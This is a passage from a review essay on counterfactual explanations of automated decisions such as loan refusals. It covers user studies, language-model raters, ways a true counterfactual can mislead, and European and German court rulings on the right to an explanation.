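Berman studies how people explain judgements to one another. The thesis examines medical experts explaining their conclusions without AI, and lay people discussing personality assessments made with AI assistance. Berman rewrote these conversations as exchanges between a person and an AI system, to find out what a system would need to do to explain things in the same way.

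People often leave out part of an argument. A loan officer might say, "We refused the loan because your savings are low," and expect the applicant to work out that the lender prefers people with more savings. This because-sentence works only if the applicant fills the gap correctly. Berman developed a way to generate such shortened arguments from a common family of statistical models, so that the conclusions they suggest match how the model reaches its outputs. In a design workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly.

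The thesis also sets out formal rules for managing a conversation, including how to handle questions that the system can't answer or that rest on a false assumption. If the applicant asks why her age counted against her and the lender doesn't use age, the useful reply is that age played no part. Glass-Box would reply "I cannot help you with this query" when it had no answer, which could leave her believing that age mattered. Berman lists an evaluation of the dialogue model as future work, so the thesis offers no evidence yet that readers learn more from a conversation than from a well-chosen sentence.

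### When a follow-up question is worth supporting

The experiments give lenders a good reason to provide more than one counterfactual, but a weaker reason to build a tool for requesting them. With two features, the lender can answer the obvious questions in advance by printing the income sentence and the savings sentence in the same letter. With the 13 features in Glass-Box, a sentence could mention any of 13 single features or 78 pairs. Those 91 sentences are too many for a letter, so it makes sense to let the applicant choose.

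Choosing which change to test helps most when the applicant knows something the lender doesn't. She may know that her income can't rise, that she is about to pay off a debt or that one entry in her record looks wrong. "What if my savings had been £17,000?" has a definite answer, but the lender couldn't have known to include it in a printed explanation. None of the experiments tested this use, because the participants were studying abstract features or invented people and had no plans of their own to test.

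Someone who only wants to check the income on her record doesn't need a conversation. Someone with no particular question doesn't need one either, and would have to learn the controls before learning anything about the model. Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible default settings, short notes on what each adjustment can reveal, and suggested what-if questions. They didn't test these ideas, but a lender could easily follow them by sending one sentence with a few suggested questions below it.

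A language model could now handle much of the conversation that Sokol and Flach worked so hard to program. It would still have to run the lender's model before answering each question, and it should restate the assumptions behind each answer. If the applicant first asks about an income of £40,000 and then asks, "What if I had £20,000 in savings?", the answer is yes if she means both changes together and no if her income stays at £30,000.

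## Testing what readers learn from the sentence

A reader can like a counterfactual sentence, or a whole conversation made of them, and still be unable to predict how the model will treat the next applicant. Testing whether readers can make such predictions takes an experiment, and researchers who invent ways to compute counterfactuals seldom run one. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test on users. Delaney and colleagues, apparently citing the same review, give the figure as 31% and add that many of these tests had too few participants, unbalanced questions or faulty statistics.

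### What a fair test needs

Suppose the invented lender wants to know whether its sentence teaches readers anything about its rule. A reader sees an applicant's income and savings, guesses the decision, and then sees the real decision with a sentence explaining it. After several dozen applicants, the reader predicts the decisions for new applicants without seeing the real decisions or any explanations. A reader who has worked out that savings count double will do well, but remembering the old sentences won't be enough. Researchers use a similar test to find out whether a language model's explanations help people predict its answers.

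A score of 70% would mean little by itself, because people also learn from the decisions alone. One comparison group should therefore see the same applicants with only the outcome, such as "The lender refused the loan." A second should read a "because" sentence about the same feature. If readers of the counterfactual sentence score higher than the first group but not the second, explaining the decision helped, but phrasing the explanation as a counterfactual may have added nothing.

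A further control is useful because a counterfactual sentence gives the reader an extra example. Someone who reads that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of £56,000 learns the decision for two sets of figures, the real one and the changed one. Over 40 applicants, the reader learns 80 decisions instead of 40, and the extra ones are all close to the pass mark. To test whether the wording matters, another group could see both sets of figures and their decisions side by side, without the sentence.

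The researcher also has to measure understanding, satisfaction and trust separately, because a reader may feel well informed without having learned much. The researcher can use the reader's predictions to measure what she has learned about the model, and her ratings to measure how she feels about it.

### The drink-driving experiment

Warren and colleagues followed most of this plan. They recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, a simulated drink-driving app that applies a standard formula to five features: units drunk, weight, gender, length of the drinking period, and whether the stomach is full or empty. In one practice case, Sarah weighs 64 kg and has drunk 4 units in 90 minutes on a full stomach, and the app puts her over the limit. Forty-one participants read counterfactual sentences (with 3 units she would have been under the limit), 43 read because-sentences (she is over because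 she drank 4), and 43 saw only the outcome.

In the training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one, along with the sentence for their group. In the testing phase, they judged 40 new cases with no decisions or sentences. Each phase had eight cases for each feature, and half of all the cases were over the limit. Half the participants got the two sets of cases in the opposite order, so that a harder set could not distort the comparison between phases.

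| Average | Counterfactual sentence | Because-sentence | Bare outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual and bare-outcome groups differed significantly in accuracy (p = .003), by about two items in 40. Readers of because-sentences did not differ significantly from either group.

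The average scores for the two kinds of sentence differed by less than one item in 40, but this doesn't show that the sentences teach equally well. The printed averages and spreads are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about half an item in favour of because-sentences to more than two items in favour of counterfactuals. An experiment of this size would detect a true gap of one item only about a quarter of the time.

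The percentages also average the training and testing phases, so they don't purely measure what people remembered once the sentences were gone. The average is still a reasonable guide, because the counterfactual group's advantage did not differ significantly between the phases. During training, participants could answer "Don't know", which the app marked as wrong, while a guess would be right about half the time. If counterfactual sentences made people more willing to guess, four fewer "Don't know" answers in 40 would be enough for a two-item gain. The data are public, so other researchers can check this.

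### How large was the gain?

The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.22 for the gain over the bare outcome, which seems to be wrong. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Both groups had a standard deviation of 0.08, so

d = (0.636 − 0.590) / 0.08 ≈ 0.58.

The p-value of .003 also suggests a larger effect size. With groups of 41 and 43, a d of 0.22 would give a p-value of about .3. The paper's effect sizes for satisfaction and trust (0.76 and 0.88) fit its averages and spreads, so the problem seems limited to the 0.22. It could be a misprint or come from a different formula. Anyone combining this experiment with others should recalculate this effect size from the data.

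By the usual conventions, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. But the correction doesn't change readers' gain of about two items in 40. The effect size is fairly large because participants' scores were close together. Even with counterfactual sentences, they got more than a third of the cases wrong, while guessing between "over" and "under" would get half wrong.

### Satisfaction and trust

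Readers of counterfactual sentences were significantly more satisfied than readers of because-sentences, and trusted the app more. The group that saw only the outcome fell in between on both measures and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The app made the same decisions for all three groups, so the differences in trust can't reflect differences in the app's reliability.

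Warren and colleagues suggest that because-sentences scored badly since they gave people no new information. Sarah's 4 units were already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual sentence added the figure of 3. The bare-outcome ratings are harder to interpret because people in this group had to judge whether "the explanation" was useful and complete on the satisfaction questionnaire, although they had not received one.

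### Categories and numbers

Participants did better on cases about gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, than on cases about units, weight or time. They also improved on these two features between training and testing, but not on the other three. This happened whichever sentence they had read, so it is weak evidence about counterfactuals in particular. Warren and colleagues think the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. Participants did better on units, which took a few values, than on weight, which took 36, or time, which took 60. Warren and colleagues recommend that programs use a category in the sentence when a number would work no better.

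The way they selected the cases could also explain the result. They kept a gender case only if switching the person's gender reversed the decision. The formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than men of the same weight who drink the same amount, so every woman in these cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could get all eight right without considering anything else. The same presumably applies to empty and full stomachs. This shortcut doesn't work for weight, because a person of 70 kg could be on either side of the limit.

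In the testing phase, the screen also told participants which feature to consider, which would have made the shortcut easier to use. A better test would include cases where the category doesn't determine the answer.

### Feeling informed

Two experiments on insulin advice show a wider gap between what people feel and what they can do. For *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) invented a system that tells people with diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Healthy volunteers imagined being the patient. One group read rules that ended with a counterfactual sentence. For example, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, but above 30 degrees it would have advised a normal one. Another group read about two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right,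 which comes close to the side-by-side control described above. A third group received no explanation.

In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations along with the system's advice. They then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and picked the deciding factor in each from three options. People who had read rules were much better at picking the factor than either of the other groups. They also rated their understanding higher than people with no explanation did. But they were not significantly better at predicting the advice.

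Across all participants, people's ratings of how well they understood the system had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how often they predicted it correctly.

The explanations may have had little to add, because even people who saw none picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Several participants also said afterwards that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. With only 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences in prediction, of about one standard deviation. It is therefore better evidence that people's feelings about an explanation can fail to match their performance than that such rules never help people predict.

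The second experiment used 45 other people and a system that was wrong a third of the time. Participants learned this from feedback on 18 situations. They then made 30 decisions with the system's advice, which two of the three groups saw with an explanation. Both of these groups followed the advice more often than the group without explanations, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions, so they must have followed more of the bad advice too.

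This result is clear for the past examples (p < .001) but fragile for the rules (p = .049), where it was sensitive to leaving out one participant who had mostly ignored the advice.

### Learning from a game

Ratings can also miss a difference in performance. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played Alien Zoo, a feeding game like the one Suffian and colleagues later used. Players fed a pack of aliens leaves from five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was. After every second round, players saw which mixtures would have worked better.

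The experiment compared two ways of choosing the better mixture. One group saw the closest mixture that would have improved the result. The other saw only "plausible" mixtures, meaning ones that appeared in the model's training data. In the loan example, the second method would give the applicant the figures from a real successful application instead of the exact £56,000. The researchers expected plausible mixtures to help more because they would show players what typical data looked like.

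The closest mixtures helped more. The difference between the two groups grew as the game went on and was significant in the last two of the 12 rounds. Yet the groups gave similar ratings for how helpful and usable the feedback was. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a mixture close to the player's own choice is easier to compare with it. They also point out that players who know nothing about aliens can't judge which diets are typical. A loan applicant knows something about normal incomes and savings, so the result may not apply to her.

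The better players could not say more about how the model worked. When asked which plants mattered, the two groups did about equally well, and the closest group was no better than chance at naming the relevant ones. Players received suggestions throughout the game, so they could do well by copying them. Pack size therefore measures how useful the suggestions were while people had them, and is weaker evidence of what they learned.

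The researchers also left out 26 of the 100 people they had recruited, 10 from the closest group and 16 from the other. Twelve of the 26 had given only positive or only negative answers in the survey. Some of them may have been careless, but someone who found all the feedback useless would also have given only negative answers.

### Better and worse alternatives

A counterfactual sentence can describe a worse result as well as a better one. A refused applicant learns what would have got her the loan. An applicant who got the loan with an income of £60,000 and savings of £12,000 could learn that the lender would have refused her if her income had been £55,000.

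Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, compared the two directions in the same game. They recruited 161 people and gave them better alternatives, worse alternatives, one of each, or no explanation:

| Feedback | Result in the game | Correct judgements about which plants matter, out of 10 | Rating of the feedback, from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better alternatives | Best, ahead of all other groups | 6.6 | 0.76 |
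| One of each | Ahead of worse alternatives and no explanation in the late rounds | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Worse alternatives | No significant difference from no explanation | 5.2 | 0.71 |
| No explanation | Lowest growth | 6.7 | 0.76 |

The ratings again did not differ significantly, even though performance varied widely. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have had no reason to choose better alternatives over worse ones, or over no explanation.

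The high knowledge score for people who saw no explanation is misleading. Many of them answered "I do not know", and the researchers removed those answers before calculating the averages. The people who remained had probably worked something out. Among the three groups with explanations, people who saw better alternatives knew significantly more about the plants than people who saw worse ones.

The goal of the game favoured better alternatives, because each one suggested a next move. Someone who only has to predict a lender's decisions might learn as much from a worse alternative, since both kinds show where the approval threshold lies. In the drink-driving experiment, where people had to predict decisions, half of the counterfactual sentences described someone going over the limit and half described someone staying under it.

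### Preferring a sentence

People's preferences also depend on what they are trying to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a program that writes counterfactual sentences about smart homes and offices, where devices follow fixed rules. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and showed them six scenes in which a device did something unexpected. For each scene, participants ranked a because-sentence, a counterfactual sentence and no explanation.

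People had no clear favourite between the two kinds of sentence. They ranked because-sentences first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also last more often. They tended to prefer because-sentences when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing and the sentence mentioned something they could act on.

Participants also rated the two kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. Because-sentences scored much higher for language (4.24 against 2.94), while counterfactuals scored slightly higher for content (3.65 against 3.53). With 17 participants, the difference in content is too small to mean much.

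Some of the counterfactual sentences were awkward. For a locked meeting room, the because-sentence was "The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m." In the counterfactual, the door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m." The low score for language may reflect the program's template more than counterfactuals in general. The paired sentences also didn't always contain the same information. When the lights were at 70%, the because-sentence gave the fact that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual was about connecting a device to the projector. A participant who preferred one of these may have been responding to the information in it rather than its form.

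Trapp and colleagues' results can help a designer decide which sentence to show first, but they don't show which one teaches people the rules, because the researchers did not ask anyone to predict what a device would do next. The results also don't contradict the higher satisfaction with counterfactuals in the drink-driving experiment, where each person saw only one kind of sentence and couldn't compare it with another.

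### Language models as raters

Testing people is slow and costs money, so researchers have tried asking language models to judge explanations instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate thousands of explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far the explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model played four roles, such as a manager or an end user with no technical background. To check its ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate a few of the same explanations, which were about whether a telephone customer would cancel.

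The human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693, based on only four text explanations, two listing counterfactual changes and two listing feature weights. Each explanation had an average rating on each of eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of numbers. If people and GPT-5.4 both gave higher marks for clarity than for revealing the model's inner workings, that alone would raise the correlation, even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearest.

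A researcher choosing between explanations needs to know whether people and GPT-5.4 rank them in the same order on each quality. For simplicity, the two orders matched perfectly. For clarity, the correlation was 0.389, and for actionability it was −0.894, meaning the orders were nearly opposite. With only four explanations, any of these figures could easily be due to chance. Still, they don't support using GPT-5.4 to judge whether a counterfactual would help an applicant act.

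GPT-5.4's ratings of simplicity correlated strongly with those of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.797) but hardly at all with those of Mistral Small 4 (0.090).

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to screen many explanations and choose which to test on people, not to replace human raters. That seems sensible for catching confusing wording. But even a language model that matched human ratings perfectly would only replace the satisfaction questionnaire, and the earlier experiments show that such ratings are a poor measure of learning. A language model also couldn't simply take the prediction test in people's place, because language models' guesses often differed from people's in Hong and Roth's study.

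### A protocol for the loan sentence

The lender could run its own test as follows:

1. Use four groups: counterfactual sentences, because-sentences, bare outcomes, and pairs of applications with their decisions but no sentence. Give every group the same applicants and the same layout.
2. Recruit about 80 people per group. If scores vary as much as in the drink-driving experiment, this gives a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of two items in 40, allowing for three comparisons with the counterfactual group. Detecting a difference of one item would take more than 300 people per group.
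3. Train everyone on 40 applicants, then remove the decisions and explanations and test them on 40 new ones, half of them successful. Include cases that defeat simple shortcuts. An applicant with an income of £55,000 and savings of £12,000 is very close to the £56,000 sentence but still fails, while one with £30,000 and £26,000 succeeds.
4. Ask what the lender would decide, not who would repay, since readers may confuse the two. Require an answer to every question and record confidence separately, so that a greater willingness to guess doesn't look like learning.
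5. Ask about felt understanding, satisfaction and trust only after the predictions. In a separate set of cases, include some mistaken decisions and see whether readers notice them.
6. Before collecting any data, publish the main comparisons and the rules for excluding people. Exclude those who fail attention checks, but not those who dislike everything.

With 80 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about one item. If readers of the counterfactual sentence predict no better than people who saw bare outcomes, the result rules out a two-item benefit, and readers did not learn the lender's rule from the sentence. If they beat the bare-outcome group but only match the because-sentence group, the counterfactual form added nothing. The same is true if they only match people who saw pairs of applications, because the benefit then came from the extra example.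 Higher satisfaction or trust would not make any of these results a success.

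## Where a true sentence misleads or falls short

A reader can pass a prediction test and still draw a false conclusion from the sentence. She may know exactly which incomes the lender accepts, yet wrongly think any way of earning £56,000 would get her the loan. Running the model again won't reveal the mistake, because the sentence is true of the model.

### Taking the model for the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactual sentences make people think that the features a model uses cause the outcome it predicts. Participants imagined advising a friend who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine features. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. An office plant presumably doesn't, and a penthouse flat is more likely a result of high pay than a cause of it.

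The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual sentence about each feature. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Everyone then gave three ratings from 0 to 100 for each feature. The first, about prediction, was whether people with the feature tend to earn more. The second was their confidence in that answer. The third, about cause, was whether they would recommend that Tom get the plant, the flat or the degree to try to raise his salary.

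People who had read the sentences gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < .001 for both). But their ratings of how well the features predict pay were not significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the system's prediction (p = .36). The sentences therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise Tom's pay, not just about what goes along with high pay. The effect came from the seven features that don't obviously affect pay. Recommendations for the other two, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, were already high and did not differ significantly between groups.

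Every sentence stated that the AI system's prediction would have been different, but this wording wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. Tešić and Hahn tested a warning in a second experiment with 271 people. Half the participants read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw counterfactual sentences, the note added that the explanations were about correlations the system had found and "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary".

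The note lowered this group's recommendations (p = .01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction, but they were still higher than those of people who had heard nothing about AI. The note seems to have cancelled the effect of the sentences, but not the effect of learning that an AI system used these features.

These p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results. The effect size Tešić and Hahn report for the first experiment, 0.03, fits their test for the recommendations only if they counted all 837 ratings as independent. But the ratings came from 93 people who gave nine each, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than 837 ratings from different people. The main result appeared in both experiments, which makes it more credible, but the benefit of the note appeared in only one. Participants also saw the note on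 its own page, with a reminder before the questions, so a lender that prints it once at the bottom of a letter should expect a smaller benefit.

The confusion does less harm to the loan applicant than to Tom. If her income rises to £56,000 and her savings stay the same, she gets the loan, whether or not income is related to repayment. If Tom buys a plant, he changes only the prediction. The risk is greatest when a model estimates something the reader wants to change, such as her salary or health. Researchers can check for this mistake by asking readers what they would advise a friend to do about the outcome itself, as Tešić and Hahn did.

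### Features and actions

Even a reader who understands that the sentence is only about the model may not be able to use it. Barocas and colleagues argue that a counterfactual sentence describes feature values, but a person can only take actions, and most actions change several features at once. The job-changer whose length of employment went back to zero is one example. The sentence may also leave out features that matter. An applicant told she needs more income and less debt has no reason to suspect that the lender also uses length of employment, so she may change jobs without knowing the risk.

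Barocas and colleagues find similar gaps in other assumptions. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long could miss the favoured range. A person may also have good reasons to ignore a change that would work. For example, someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just to get a loan.

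Each assumption has a sign that it has failed and at least a partial remedy:

| Assumption | Sign that it fails | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else changes | A common way to make the change also alters another feature the model uses | Name the feature that must stay the same, or use a causal model |
| Moving towards the target always helps | The output switches back, or the score falls, as the feature rises | Give a range, or train the model so that its score can only rise with the feature |
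| There is only one kind of approval | The lender offers different interest rates | State the rate in the sentence |
| The model stays the same | The lender retrains it before she applies again | Promise to honour the stated condition for a set time |
| The change suits her life | She would refuse to make it even though it would work | Ask her what she can change, or offer alternatives |

A lender can deal with the first four itself, although it may lack the knowledge a causal model requires. Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of the problem when they suggested calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the sentence describes a realistic situation. But the lender would still have to guess which career change the applicant has in mind.

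The last assumption is harder to deal with because the lender doesn't know enough about her life. To give advice that respects her choices, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. People tell their lawyers such things, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender doesn't. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest exploring a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions.

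The paradox is less severe if the applicant volunteers a few limits, such as the largest pay rise she could expect. Interviews of this kind predicted people's preferences fairly well in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. But she would still need assurance that the lender won't use her answers to set a higher price.

Barocas and colleagues also want researchers to follow people who were refused and later succeeded, and to record what they did in between. Such records would show which actions lead to approval and what else changes along the way. The loan experiments described earlier can't provide these records because the refusals were simulated and nobody had to act on the advice.

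### The provider's choice among true sentences

The distance formula selects one sentence from many that are equally true, and the lender selects the formula. For the applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £12,000, each choice leaves something out:

| Condition in the sentence | What she would fail to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Income of £56,000 | That savings count, so spending them could cost her the loan |
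| Savings of £25,000 | That a pay rise would also help |
| Income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000 | That a larger change in either one would be enough |
| Income of £43,000, with savings rising to £18,500 | That £43,000 isn't enough if she saves less than predicted |
| Income of £82,000 | That £26,000 less would have been enough |

The lender may have its own reasons to prefer one true sentence over another. Suppose it charges 15% interest to applicants who score at least 80 but below 100, and 8% to those who score 100 or more. The sentence giving an income of £56,000 is still true, but only for the 15% loan. To get the cheaper loan, she would have needed an income of £76,000 or savings of £35,000. Barocas and colleagues warn that a borrower in this position may assume the first rate is the only one available, and that a lender could choose which rate to explain based on its own profit.

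A true sentence can also hide discrimination. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but deducts 26 points from anyone over 60. A 63-year-old with an income of £56,000 and savings of £12,000 scores 54 instead of 80. "If your income had been £82,000, you would have been offered the loan" and "If you had been 60, you would have been offered the loan" are both true. A program that excludes age because nobody can get younger will print only the first. Barocas and colleagues point out that such an explanation could make a person think her refusal depended on things within her control.

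The applicant can't detect this from her own letter, but an auditor with access to the model can test for it by changing only the age of each refused applicant and counting how many refusals become approvals. If many do and few letters mention age, the sentences chosen for the letters leave out the reason that matters most.

Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one, and the grid of cards in Bove and colleagues' experiment did help readers. Barocas and colleagues object that enough explanations would reveal the model, as repeated questions to Glass-Box could, so companies that want to keep it secret will resist providing them.

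This objection is strong for a very simple model but much weaker for a large one. The income and savings sentences together reveal the invented lender's weighted sum. Revealing the same kind of rule with thirty features would take thirty exact sentences, each giving separate information, and a less regular model would take more. A three-sentence letter therefore reveals little about such a model, although applicants who pool their letters could learn more.

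Giving an applicant several sentences doesn't remove the lender's power to choose, because the lender also chooses the set. Three sentences about different combinations of income and savings would still leave out age. A better set would cover different features and include any protected characteristic that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. A lender that had to disclose its method couldn't pick the most convenient sentence for each applicant, although the method could still favour the lender.

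### Judges who set the counterfactuals aside

Some readers don't see why they should consider an imaginary case. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting judges in two US states. The judges' courts used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The tool uses nine facts, including age and criminal history, and a separate table turns its scores into a recommendation about release.

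The judges thought aloud as they decided invented cases based on real ones. They first saw the defendant's details and the tool's recommendation. They then saw a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision. The researchers hoped that judges would learn from the list how sensitive the tool was. For instance, if the recommendation would have been different without one old conviction, a judge might ask what that conviction was for.

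All eight judges at first took the counterfactual changes as real. One read that the defendant had missed court once instead of twice and thought this was new information about him. Others couldn't understand how the same defendant could have changes pointing in both directions. Outside a study, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction that never happened.

The judges generally ignored the changes when the researchers explained that they were hypothetical. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another became more convinced that the original decision was right.

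After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge could use them. The next four judges could explain the idea back, but they still misread the counterfactuals in a case and then set them aside, as the first four had.

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may explain the judges' response. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if someone had acted differently. The counterfactuals in the study instead changed a defendant's past record, which nobody could alter by the time of the hearing. But the response may also have been partly sensible. Several judges said they relied more on the charge and the defendant's history than on the tool, so they would have had little use for knowing what would have changed its recommendation.

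One judge did see a use for the counterfactuals. The judge would have doubted the tool if a small change had caused a large jump in the recommendation, and might have used a sensitive factor as a reason to ask for more information at a hearing. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that letting judges ask about particular changes themselves might make the counterfactuals' purpose clearer, but nobody in the study tried this.

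The study had only eight judges and one layout, so it can't show how common the reaction is. The layout listed altered facts under the headings "less restrictive" and "more restrictive", which may be easier to mistake for an update than a full sentence with "would have recommended". A simple check for this misreading is to ask readers to state the actual facts of the case after seeing the explanation. The result also applies more to people who receive a model's advice about someone else than to a refused applicant, who has a reason to care what would have changed the output.

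### Whether a sentence is enough to contest a decision

An applicant may want to argue that the lender used a wrong figure, relied on something it shouldn't have, or overlooked unusual circumstances. Suppose the lender recorded her savings as £12,000 when she has £26,000. With the right figure, her score would be 82 and she would get the loan. The sentence about an income of £56,000 is true of the record the lender used, but it gives her no reason to check her savings, the only point on which she would win.

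In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what information a person needs in order to challenge an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. But the credit assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

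The Court of Justice held that when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person, the GDPR gives her a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and why it produced its result. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had thought the law did not go this far. The right's main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

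Under the judgment, the national court decides whether counterfactual information would be transparent and intelligible enough in a case like this one. But the person must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The £56,000 sentence alone would seem to fail this test because it doesn't mention savings. A set of sentences covering each item of data might pass.

If the company's real assessment differed from the one it showed the customer, the company also has to explain the difference. A counterfactual sentence computed from the wrong assessment would not help her, even if it were true of that assessment.

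A company can't refuse to disclose information simply by calling its method a trade secret. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the company must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

German courts have since applied these rules to credit scores. In April 2025, a regional court held that the explanation must cover which data affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). By September 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was about to rule in four other cases on how much the credit bureau SCHUFA had to disclose (Janal, 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*).

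SCHUFA won all four appeals on 21 October, and a court in Dresden must now rehear the cases, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. But according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges held that SCHUFA must explain its rating of each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings if the score determined whether a company did business with the person. SCHUFA can't avoid this with a general claim of secrecy. The judges also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers, though they questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

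These rulings call for something closer to feature weights than to a counterfactual sentence. But a reader may not be able to tell from the weights alone what would have changed the decision, as the system with features A, B and C showed. Since a counterfactual sentence can omit data that affected the decision, an applicant who wants to contest it needs both, along with the values the lender recorded for her.

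For the invented lender, one sentence could provide all of this: "We added your income of £30,000 to twice your savings of £12,000, and the total of £54,000 was below the £80,000 you needed." Its formula is simple, unlike the "complex mathematical formula" that the Court of Justice rejected. The applicant could spot the wrong savings figure at once and work out that either an income of £56,000 or savings of £25,000 would have been enough. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features can't write such a sentence. It would have to list the data that counted most, with their recorded values and weights, and add a few changes it had checked against the model.
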